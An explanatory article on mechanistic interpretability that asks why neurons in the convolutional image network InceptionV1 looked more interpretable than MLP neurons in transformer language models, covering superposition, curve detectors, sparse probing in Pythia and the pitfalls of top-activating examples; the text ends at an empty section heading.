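# Why neurons in convolutional image networks looked more interpretable than neurons in transformers

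## Neurons, features and superposition in the two kinds of network

Artificial neural networks consist of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Training sets the weights that control these steps to whatever values make the output good, so even the people who built a network do not know what the numbers in its middle layers stand for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. This would be easiest if every unit in the network tracked one thing that a person can name.

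Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, they concluded that the typical neuron, or failing that some combination of neurons, was understandable. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons in large language models seemed rarely to match a clean feature. Chris Olah worked on both papers, so a disagreement between two schools does not explain the contrast, though one school could still have judged the two kinds of network differently.

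### What a neuron is in each network

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet. The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and gives a score to each of the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet competition, many of which are dog breeds. Between the image and the scores, it computes a stack of grids, and each position on a grid has one number per channel. To compute a channel's number at a given position, the network multiplies every number in a small patch of the previous grid by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies the activation function ReLU, which keeps a positive result and replaces a negative one with zero.

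A convolutional channel applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it acts as a single detector. Interpretability researchers call each of these channels a neuron of InceptionV1. On a grid of 28 by 28 positions, one neuron produces 784 activations for a single image.

Most of the network consists of Inception modules, which run four branches side by side. One branch applies 1×1 convolutions, which take in a single position. Two more apply 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions, each after a 1×1 "reduction" that reduces the number of channels. The fourth takes the largest value in each neighbourhood, then applies a 1×1 convolution. The module then joins the channels of all four branches into one layer. Szegedy and colleagues labelled the modules 3a, 3b, 4a and so on up to 5b; the interpretability literature calls them mixed3a, mixed3b and so on. A ReLU follows every convolution, including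 the reductions. Olah and colleagues nevertheless multiplied the weights of each reduction and the convolution after it into one matrix, ignoring the ReLU between them, so the neurons they described are those of the joined layers.

A transformer language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a series of blocks strung along a residual stream. The stream holds one vector for each token. It begins as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the word, and every later layer adds its output to it. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and then an MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, also known as the feedforward layer), which works on each token's vector separately. If r is that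 vector, the MLP layer computes

h = φ(W_in r), and then r + W_out h.

The matrix W_in turns r into a longer list, the activation function φ acts on each entry separately, and W_out maps the result back to the size of the stream. The entries of h are the neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so about 4,000 for a stream of 1,000 dimensions. In transformers, φ has often been GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that lets small negative values through.

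An MLP neuron uses the same weights for every token, just as a channel uses the same weights at every image position. The two networks differ more in how their neurons are connected. In InceptionV1, a neuron takes its input from neurons in the previous layer. In a transformer, everything that passes from one MLP layer to a later one goes through the residual stream, which is far narrower than the layers it connects. Elhage and colleagues count 100 times as many neurons before the midpoint of a 50-layer model as the stream has dimensions, and 100 times as many after it.

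### Features, and neurons that respond to one or several

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "curve facing left" or "text in French". The term is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and were satisfied with none of them. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes a chemical structure that a protein-folding model relies on but no chemist has yet named. They used the third definition, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. It also assumes that a wide enough network would have neurons that each represent one feature, which is one of the points in dispute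 when image networks are compared with transformers.

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. InceptionV1 has both kinds. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is neuron 55 in layer 4e, which fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether the three shared some property by generating images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

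People decide whether the things a neuron responds to are unrelated, and they may miss a connection. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, could not rule out that some puzzling neurons track real properties for which people have no concept. For a neuron that responds to both paws and car fronts, though, they thought it simpler to suppose that the network had combined separate things. Olah and colleagues did find a meaningful property behind a family of InceptionV1 neurons that had at first baffled them. These neurons respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, a useful cue for the edge of an object against a blurred background.

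### Why the question makes sense only for some coordinates

Much of this research assumes that a layer's activations form a vector and that each feature is a direction in the space of such vectors. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. In an early example from word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". Under this assumption, a neuron is monosemantic when one feature's direction lies along the neuron's axis and no other feature's direction has a component along that axis.

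The axes of the residual stream are not special, so we shouldn't expect its individual coordinates to be interpretable. Layers add to the stream and take input from it only through matrices. Suppose we replace every matrix W that writes to the stream with M W, and every matrix A that reads from it with A M⁻¹, where M is any invertible matrix. If the stream used to hold the vector r, it now holds M r. A layer that used to receive A r now receives (A M⁻¹)(M r), which equals A r, so the model gives the same output for every text. But coordinate 17 of M r is generally a different mixture from coordinate 17 of r. Two models can therefore behave identically and have entirely different coordinates, so what coordinate 17 means depends on an arbitrary choice.

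The trick fails in an MLP layer because the activation function treats each coordinate separately. If two neurons have inputs 1 and −1, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the order matters, the network's design fixes the axes along which the function acts. Such a layer has a privileged basis, and researchers usually reserve the word "neuron" for its axes. InceptionV1 has a layer like this after every convolution. In a transformer, the MLP activations have a privileged basis, but the embeddings, the residual stream and the vectors inside attention do not.

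Trained transformers depart somewhat from the theory. Tim Dettmers had reported that in large transformers a few residual-stream coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had between 20 and 60 such outliers among its 1,280 coordinates. When they rotated the trained model at random, its loss hardly changed, and models they trained with random rotations built in did as well as the ordinary one, so transformers do not need the special coordinates. They ruled out rounding errors and the layers that rescale activations as causes, and provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam, a training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. A follow-up post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged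 basis in transformer*, explains why they suspected Adam. If the parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards, plain gradient descent produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one. This would explain why some coordinates are unusually large, but it does not show that those coordinates have meanings people can name.

A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons during training but does not guarantee it. InceptionV1's channels and a transformer's MLP neurons both have a privileged basis, so this alone cannot explain why the channels looked more interpretable. Either the pressure towards alignment is weaker in transformers, or something else in them opposes it more strongly.

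### Superposition as an explanation of polysemantic neurons

The favoured candidate for that opposing force is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues distinguished superposition, a hypothesis about how features are stored, from polysemanticity, which anyone can observe by looking at what a neuron fires for. The term "superposition" goes back to *Zoom In*, which used it to describe how InceptionV1 spread a car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs.

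Superposition is geometrically plausible. A space of m dimensions can hold only m directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. Features whose directions are not exactly perpendicular interfere with one another. For example, suppose three features share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart, and each feature's strength is measured by projecting the activation vector onto its direction. When only the first is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU removes the two false ones. When the first and second are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each of the two is measured at half its true strength. Superposition works as long as features seldom occur together and a nonlinear function removes the false readings.

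Superposition depends on how many features a network represents, which may be far fewer than the data contains. In the notation of *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a theoretical study of small artificial networks, a layer of width m that represents r of n features can keep them at right angles if r is at most m, but they must overlap if r exceeds m. A network trained on data with millions of features could therefore have no superposition if it represented a small enough fraction of them. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons. The pressure towards it is probably stronger there, because no privileged basis counteracts it.

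If a layer has more features than neurons, some of its neurons must respond to more than one feature. But a neuron can also respond to several features in a layer that has more neurons than features. Suppose an MLP layer has to multiply two quantities, x and y. ReLU neurons cannot multiply directly, but xy equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and several ReLU neurons together can approximate each square with a piecewise linear function. Some of those neurons take x + y as their input and fire when either x or y is large. Someone who varied x and y one at a time would record a neuron with two unrelated triggers, even though the layer has more than two neurons and only two quantities to handle. One could reply, with some justification, that x + y is the real feature and the observer tested the wrong ones.

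If a layer has few features and they merely lie off the neuron axes, a change of basis can bring them out. Under superposition no change of basis is enough, because a basis has only as many axes as the layer has neurons. Researchers then use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a layer's activations with a few active units from a much larger set, in the hope that each unit corresponds to one feature. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used this method to find curve features that a neuron-by-neuron search had missed. A transcoder also has a wide, sparse middle layer, but it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input.

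### Five candidate explanations

Neurons in InceptionV1 may have looked much more interpretable than neurons in transformers partly because of how researchers judged them. Researchers commonly guess a neuron's meaning from its top-activating examples, the inputs on which it fires most strongly, and people may see what a row of pictures has in common faster than they would for a page of text fragments.

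The other explanations concern the networks and their data, and several could hold at once. The activation function is an obvious candidate, since ReLU and GELU treat negative inputs differently and may differ in how strongly they encourage features to align with individual neurons. Activation sparsity, the share of neurons that are inactive on a given input, is another, because when few neurons fire, each has to represent more of the input by itself. Activation sparsity is different from feature sparsity, which is how rarely a feature is present in the data. A language model may benefit from a feature that marks one particular famous person, and the rarer such features are, the less interference superposition causes. If a layer spreads each rare feature over many neurons, many neurons will be active at any moment even though the features are sparse.

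Layer width is the remaining possible explanation. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories may need to represent fewer concepts per neuron than one that predicts any kind of text. If the shortage of neurons is the cause, a wide enough transformer should have interpretable neurons even with GELU.

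## What was found in InceptionV1 and in early transformer language models

InceptionV1 owes its reputation for interpretable neurons mostly to Circuits, a series of articles that a group at OpenAI began publishing in the online journal Distill in March 2020. At the time, researchers disagreed about whether neurons in image networks had meanings. Many assumed that these networks detect edges, then shapes, then objects. Others suspected that a neuron which seemed to detect eyes or wheels was really responding to a texture or another pattern that often appears alongside them. The group wanted at least one case that sceptics would have to accept, and chose neurons that detect curves.

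### Ten curve detectors and the evidence for them

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) gave practical reasons for studying these neurons. Almost everyone accepts that the first layer of an image network contains edge detectors, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Artificial curves are easy to draw. The neurons sit only a few layers above the image, so researchers can trace their inputs back to the pixels.

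Ten neurons in layer mixed3b detect curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds to one orientation, and together they cover most orientations. Olah and colleagues listed seven kinds of evidence for this description, four from the images that make the neurons fire and three from the weights.

Feature visualization, which generates images that activate a neuron as strongly as possible, always produces curves for these neurons, even when the procedure also favors images that differ from one another. This is evidence that curves cause the neurons to fire, because the procedure adds something to the image only if it raises the activation.

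Cammarata took more than 800 photographs from across the range of activations of one curve neuron, number 379, and labelled them without looking at the activations. He labelled each as a curve, an imperfect curve, no curve, or a curve facing the wrong way. The strong activations came almost entirely from curves. Many of the top images showed clocks, but the group found that the neuron was responding to the curves in them. They established this by multiplying the activations in the previous layer by the weights leading to neuron 379, which shows what in each image made it fire.

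Weak activations were harder to explain, and they are far more common. Neuron 379 fires on only 11% of the image patches in the dataset, usually weakly. When the group weighted each activation by its strength and frequency, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors, because their tracing method revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had marked as having none. They may well be right, but the check is not independent, because neuron 379 gets most of its input from simpler curve and line detectors. A picture of that input will tend to contain curves whatever the photograph shows.

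Drawings avoid the labelling problem because the experimenter knows exactly what is in them. The best ones excited the curve neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. The neurons' activation depended strongly on orientation and little on colour or brightness. They also responded partially to straight edges at the right orientation, which one can think of as curves with an infinite radius. But changes to a drawing that a person could barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations.

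When a photograph that excites one of the ten curve neurons is rotated, that neuron's activation fades and the neuron for the neighbouring orientation starts to fire. The ten neurons leave two large gaps in the range of orientations. Other neurons, which each respond to curves at two different orientations, partly fill these gaps, and the extra curve features that sparse autoencoders found in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* also help to fill them. So even in the family that researchers treat as the model of interpretable neurons, some curve features apparently had no dedicated neuron.

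The weights support the same interpretation as the images. A curve neuron in mixed3b receives a 5×5 grid of weights from each simpler curve detector in the previous layer. When the two detect the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the later neuron fires when the image contains a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. Curve detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights, so they suppress it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) followed the connections forward and found that neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the curve neurons as inputs. They also set all the weights of a small network by hand according to this account and compared its neurons with the learned ones on drawn curves. The two responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations.

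Few neurons in any network have had this much scrutiny. The handmade version is especially persuasive, since someone who had misunderstood the neuron would be unlikely to rebuild it. The evidence doesn't rule out that a curve neuron also responds to something rare, and Cammarata and colleagues claimed only that a second function would have to be rare. They expected to spend a week on the curve neurons but spent months. They argued that for most neurons a researcher can identify the main function within seconds from a feature visualization and a set of top-activating photographs, as they had for the curve neurons. Most of what people believe about InceptionV1's other neurons is based on this quicker method.

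### The other neurons of the early layers

The first five layers of InceptionV1 contain 1,056 neurons, which the Circuits group sorted into families. Most neurons in the first layer detect edges at particular angles or contrasts between colours. Neurons in the second respond to an edge regardless of which side is darker. About a quarter of those in the third detect lines, and others detect corners and very small curves. Some neurons in the fourth layer, mixed3a, detect small circles, triangles or the absence of colour. Some in the fifth, mixed3b, detect the boundaries of objects, spirals, fur that parts like hair, or rough outlines of heads.

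The group interpreted each family using the one before, so the labels supported one another. For example, if a circle neuron takes input from curve neurons arranged in a ring, both labels become more credible. But the researchers described the families as ad hoc and suspected that only some were real groupings. They had studied a few neurons for months and others for a few minutes. They also reported that many neurons in mixed3b had no simple description, such as those that seemed partway to detecting an animal's body part but still responded to much else.

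Some of these families appear in other convolutional networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors, and neurons that respond to fine texture next to smooth texture, in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. They also found similar low-level neurons in networks trained to recognise places rather than objects. They called this evidence anecdotal, and it covers only simple features from early layers.

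In later layers, InceptionV1 also has neurons that each seem to represent one kind of object. One responds to dog heads facing either way. The group found that, over several layers, the network has separate neurons for left-facing and right-facing heads, and each set suppresses the other. The dog-head neuron takes input from both sets. It responds to two quite different arrangements of snout, ears and neck, but it still has a single meaning because both are dog heads.

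Neurons like this one make it harder to decide what counts as polysemantic. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune studied neurons that respond to several kinds of image in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016). In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues described a neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons as faceted, because the three share a meaning. They reserved "polysemantic" for neurons that fire for unrelated things, such as dice and poetry. They admitted that the distinction is subjective, because no one has defined what it takes for two things to share a meaning.

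### Cars among the dogs

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, so interpretability doesn't sharply separate convolutional image networks from transformers. The 2017 article *Feature Visualization*, by Chris Olah and two co-authors, discussed this neuron. Its existence doesn't explain why a network would have such neurons. Perhaps training didn't separate cats from cars.

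Olah and colleagues found a case that makes this unlikely, at least for cars. Layer mixed4c has a neuron that detects cars and nothing else that they could find. It responds to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. Its weights to the next layer spread the car feature across a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of passing it to another dedicated car neuron.

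They proposed that this saves neurons. The network has many dog neurons because its categories include many dog breeds, and photographs rarely show a car and a dog at the same spot. Suppose three neurons each respond to a different breed, and a car activates all three. If a later neuron adds up their activations and has a threshold too high for a single breed to reach, it will fire for cars but not for dogs. The network then has a car feature without a neuron reserved for it, but it makes an error whenever the three breeds appear together. Olah and colleagues named this arrangement superposition.

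The evidence at that point came from one circuit in one network. It showed that polysemantic neurons can form after a network has already separated the features, but the proposed explanation, that this makes room for more features, was a conjecture. Confirming it would require showing that the layer represents more features than it has neurons, and the 2020 article did not include this count.

### Word senses in embeddings

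Researchers who study language had reached a similar idea by another route, and had used the same word. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked what happens to a word with several meanings when a model has only one vector for it. The word "tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. They found that its embedding is roughly a weighted sum,

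v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie, clothing) + α₂ v(tie, match) + α₃ v(tie, fasten),

where each vector on the right is the one the word would have had if it had only that meaning. In their theory, each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense.

They tested this by picking pairs of unrelated words, replacing both members of each pair with one made-up word throughout a large body of text, and training a vector for it. Each made-up word had two known senses, so they could compute the vector the theory predicts. With ten pairs, the cosine similarity between the trained and predicted vectors was about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated vectors score near 0. It was still above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, when the made-up words had replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

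The parts of a weighted sum can't be recovered from the sum alone, because any vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for a set of directions that all words could share, with each word using at most five. About 2,000 directions worked best, in a space of only 300 dimensions. The directions for "tie" lay near groups of words such as "trousers, blouse, waistcoat", "scoreline, goalless, equaliser" and "wires, cables, wiring". The fifth direction was a mistake, lying near words about opera singers. Such mistakes were common in the last direction or two for each word.

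This is superposition as the term is now used, and Gurnee and colleagues credit this paper with the first observation of it. The method is close to that of a sparse autoencoder. The case differs from the car circuit in that word vectors of this kind have no privileged basis, and the mixing is unavoidable because the model has only one vector for a word with several meanings. InceptionV1 had a clean neuron for cars and could in principle have kept it.

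### What people saw in the neurons of a transformer

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), published the same year as the first Circuits articles, Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined the MLP neurons of a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text. Each layer has 4,096 ReLU neurons. They treated each neuron as a pair of vectors, a key and a value. The key is the neuron's row of W_in and determines which texts activate it. The value is its column of W_out, which the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.

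"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" (Geva et al., 2021) examined 10 random neurons from each layer of a 16-layer language model, 160 in all. It measured each neuron's activation on every beginning of every sentence in the training data (the first word, the first two words, and so on). For each neuron, a graduate student in language processing then read the 25 beginnings with the highest activations and looked for patterns that at least three of them shared. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the beginnings fitted at least one pattern. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, typically a shared last word, as with a layer 1 neuron that fired on beginnings ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 they were more often about meaning, as with a layer 16 neuron for television shows.

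A separate test on 1,600 neurons supported this division. Geva and colleagues deleted the last word from the texts that most activated each neuron and measured how much the activation changed. It changed less in the upper layers, as expected if those neurons respond more to a text's topic than to its last word.

The student annotators counted patterns, which can overlap in meaning, so 3.6 patterns per neuron does not mean 3.6 unrelated meanings. One neuron in layer 6, for example, fired on texts about the military that end in "base" or "bases", where the topic and the last word are related. If the students had applied the same rules to curve neuron 379, they might well have listed clocks and curves as separate patterns. The count could also be too low, because the students saw only the 25 texts that activated each neuron most strongly, and between 20% and 35% of those texts fitted no pattern.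 Still, they could describe something about every neuron in the sample, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that transformer neurons are unintelligible.

The values were less readable. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of possible next words and compared the top word with the word that actually followed the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10. In higher layers, agreement rose to about 3.5%, which is far above the chance rate of about 0.0004% but still leaves out most neurons. A few neurons matched very well, such as one in layer 15 that favoured the next word "each". That word did follow in 68% of the neuron's top 50 texts, including one about wasps and bees where it came after "resemble". A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of texts the layer's favoured word differed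 from that of every neuron in it. So even if each neuron has a describable pattern, one cannot tell what the layer does from any single neuron.

Anthropic, the AI company where Olah later worked, was less optimistic about MLP layers. The framework for transformers that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues published in 2021 dealt mainly with models that had no MLP layers. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a forum summary of the company's next paper on the subject, says the earlier work could not make much progress on these layers. The next paper, *Softmax Linear Units*, estimated that about 35% of neurons in an ordinary transformer were interpretable. More recent estimates are higher. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the finding stated in its title, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse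 in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the units of a sparse autoencoder.

### Searching for known features in Pythia

Geva and colleagues started from neurons and asked people what those neurons meant. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues instead started from more than 100 features that people can name, such as "this text is in French" or "this word is a verb", and searched for the neurons that represent them. They used seven models from Pythia, a family of transformers from the research group EleutherAI. The models have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and use GELU as their activation function.

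Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether a feature is present. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in the layer, so its success shows only that the information is somewhere in the layer. A sparse probe can use at most k neurons. For each feature and layer, they trained probes with k lowered from 256 to 1 and tested them on new text. They scored each probe with F1, which is high only when the probe finds most cases of the feature and raises few false alarms. If a probe with k = 1 scores well, a single neuron tracks the feature closely.

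This design can find clean neurons that a random sample would miss, but it cannot show what share of neurons are clean, because it selects the best neuron for each feature. A good score for k = 1 also doesn't prove that the neuron is monosemantic. One neuron scored above 0.95 at detecting the titles of scientific papers, yet titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations over the raw text. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the ordinary text in the test set to lower the score.

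### Word sequences in the early layers

The tokens "social" and "security" mean something different together than apart, and a name such as "Harvard" may be split into two tokens. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that neurons in a transformer's early layers combine such tokens into useful units. Because there are so many possible units, Gurnee and colleagues expected to find superposition in these layers. They chose 21 compound terms, including "social security" and "prime factors", and searched for neurons that fire on the full term but not on other pairs containing one of its words.

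"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" reported many neurons that almost perfectly separated a two-word term from word pairs containing only one of its words. Over a much wider range of text, the same neurons fired for large numbers of unrelated word sequences. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model, for example, fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In 16 of its top 20 examples from 10 billion tokens of training text, it fired on the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those examples would have mistaken it for a highly specific neuron.

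A group of mixed neurons could still pick out a single feature. Gurnee and colleagues took three neurons from the same layer that all fired on "social security". Each also fired on other sequences, sometimes more strongly, but these sequences mostly differed from neuron to neuron. The sum of the three activations was almost always higher for "social security" than for any other pair of words they observed. Olah and colleagues had proposed this arrangement for cars and dogs, and Gurnee and colleagues measured it in a language model.

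Word sequences suit this arrangement especially well. Only one two-word sequence can end at a given token, so two of these features are never present at once, which rules out the kind of interference that is hardest to correct. A sequence is also either present or absent, so the neurons need not represent how much of it there is.

The neurons might have been mixed because the features pointed in directions unrelated to the neuron axes, even if there were enough neurons for every feature. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best single neurons for each compound term with the 50 best directions from a random set. The neurons predicted the terms better, so the neuron axes matter to how the layer stores these features. Their argument that there are more features than neurons is indirect. A large model responds appropriately to more people, phrases and facts than it has neurons.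 The argument is plausible, but it depends on the model needing a separate feature for each person or phrase. The weights also fit the hypothesis. In theory, neurons that store many sparse features should have large input weights and strongly negative constants, which keep them silent unless the match is good. The first quarter of the layers had this pattern far more than the rest.

### The French neuron and others like it

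In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that looked monosemantic. One fires on almost every token of French text and almost nowhere else. Others respond to code in the programming language Go or to documents from the US patent office. The Go neuron appears to help the model interpret ambiguous words. Many programming languages use "return", for example, but the neuron fires on it only in Go code.

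They also tested the neurons by fixing their activations at zero. If a neuron matters for French, this should make the model worse at predicting French text but not other text. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, removing the French neuron this way raised the loss on French text by an average of 8%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000 neurons, removing one neuron raised it by only 0.2%. The effect on other text was small in both models. The test confirms that these neurons help the models predict French, although in the larger model either many neurons contribute or others can compensate when one is removed.

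Even so, Gurnee and colleagues did not claim to have proven the French neuron monosemantic. It also fires on French names in English text, which could count as an exception or as part of the same concept. A rare second trigger could also exist somewhere among billions of tokens. Other neurons were at first misinterpreted. Neurons that seemed to recognise athletes in different sports responded to everything about those sports, except the supposed hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada.

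Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but the trend varied by feature. Some features gained a neuron of their own only in the larger models, while others barely changed. A feature can also become harder to find in a larger model. For example, a small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting in online posts.

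### How large the gap was

As of 2023, Gurnee and colleagues considered monosemantic neurons convincingly demonstrated in image classifiers, but knew of no equally rigorous demonstration in a transformer language model. Part of this difference reflects effort, since nobody had yet spent months studying ten neurons in a transformer and rebuilding them by hand. The gap cannot be expressed as a ratio because Olah and colleagues gave no percentage for InceptionV1 to compare with the 35% for an ordinary transformer.

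InceptionV1 and Pythia both contain clean and mixed neurons, but in different layers. In InceptionV1 the best evidence for clean neurons comes from the early layers, and the best-known mixed neurons are in the later modules. In Pythia the early layers are the most mixed, and the cleaner neurons are mostly in the middle layers. The gap is therefore one of degree, and its size depends on which layers one compares. For example, a curve detector seems much cleaner than the neuron that fires on "prime factors", but Pythia's French neuron is cleaner than an InceptionV1 dog neuron that also responds to cars.

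## How neurons were judged, and what newer tests of transformer neurons show

Part of the gap may come from differences in how researchers judged the two kinds of network. Cammarata, Goh and their colleagues spent months on ten curve neurons in InceptionV1, but thought a few seconds of looking at images was enough for most other neurons. People who judged transformer neurons had to read text. Geva and colleagues gave graduate students 25 sentence beginnings per neuron, and the raters behind the estimate that 35% of neurons in an ordinary transformer are interpretable spent a minute or two on each neuron's text snippets.

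Text is harder to judge quickly than images. Someone who sees ten photographs of dogs can tell at once what they share. Ten passages of text share many things, and the neuron may be responding to the last word, the grammar, the topic or the language. A rater who runs out of time will mark the neuron as uninterpretable even if it has a clear meaning. Raters also have less evidence about neurons that respond to text. Feature visualization works by changing pixels in tiny steps, and words can't be changed that way, so it is much harder to generate a text that excites a neuron as strongly as possible. Both differences would make transformer neurons look less interpretable than they are. But researchers also relied on top-activating examples in both kinds of network, and these tend to make neurons look more interpretable than they are.

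### Why the strongest examples mislead

A neuron's top-activating examples are a tiny and unusual sample of its activations. If a neuron fires on 1% of 10 million tokens, it fires 100,000 times, so a list of the 20 strongest cases covers one firing in 5,000. If French text drives the neuron to a strength of 10, while recipes and legal notices never drive it above 6, the list will contain only French, even if recipes and notices cause most of the firings. The neuron will then look monosemantic even though it is polysemantic at lower activations.

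The meaning a neuron appears to have also depends on which texts are used to test it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a transformer from Google that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through it: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages chosen for question answering, other Wikipedia text, and novels. The Quora sentences that gave the highest values for coordinate 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from the question-answering passages began with a date, such as the day in 1940 when a British pilot rammed a German bomber. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each collection on its own suggests a clear meaning for the coordinate, but the meanings differ.

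Two annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Some sets held the top sentences for one of 25 coordinates, others held the top sentences for one of 33 random directions, and 29 sets held random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for coordinates, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Each coordinate had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

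Bolukbasi and colleagues traced this mostly to the way BERT arranges sentences. It places sentences with similar meanings close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be near each other and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the outermost Quora questions lie in a different area from the outermost sentences from novels. A list of top examples will therefore look coherent whether or not the direction represents a concept in the model.

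They also looked for words that become steadily more or less frequent along a coordinate. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of coordinate-word pairs had such a trend. Only 7.4% had one in both the novels and the question-answering passages, compared with about 6% expected if trends in the two collections were independent.

The "neurons" in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study are coordinates of BERT's final output and don't pass through an activation function of their own. They have no privileged basis, so we should expect them to be no more interpretable than random directions. Gurnee and colleagues tested real MLP neurons and found that these neurons detected compound terms better than random directions did. The BERT study therefore weakens evidence that rests on top examples alone, but it doesn't show that MLP neurons lack meaning. The students in Geva and colleagues' study found a pattern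 for all 160 neurons in the sample, but they read only Wikipedia text and had no random directions for comparison.

If top examples make transformer neurons look more interpretable than they are, that cannot explain why those neurons looked less interpretable than InceptionV1's. Top examples may have had the same effect on InceptionV1's neurons, which researchers judged mainly on photographs from ImageNet, a single collection with many pictures of dogs. Researchers also checked the curve neurons using drawings from outside ImageNet, but most other neurons had no such check.

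A list of the strongest examples can also hide a clear meaning. Most recent language models have gated MLP layers, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights. If r is the vector in the residual stream, the neuron computes g = w_gate · r and u = w_up · r, and its activation is

a = σ(g) u,

where σ is a smooth relative of ReLU such as GELU. Since u can be negative, so can the activation. When g is negative, σ(g) is usually a small negative number, so the activation is weak and has the opposite sign to u.

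In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) sort a neuron's examples into four groups by the signs of g and u. They looked at a neuron with output weights that point towards the word "again", in the last layer of the open language model OLMo-7B. When g and u were both positive, the strongest examples, which included "door" and the end of "volcanoes", had no obvious pattern. When both were negative, the neuron fired mostly where "again" was a likely next word, such as after "once". These activations are small, so a list of the neuron's strongest firings would have left them out.

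### How far to trust feature visualizations

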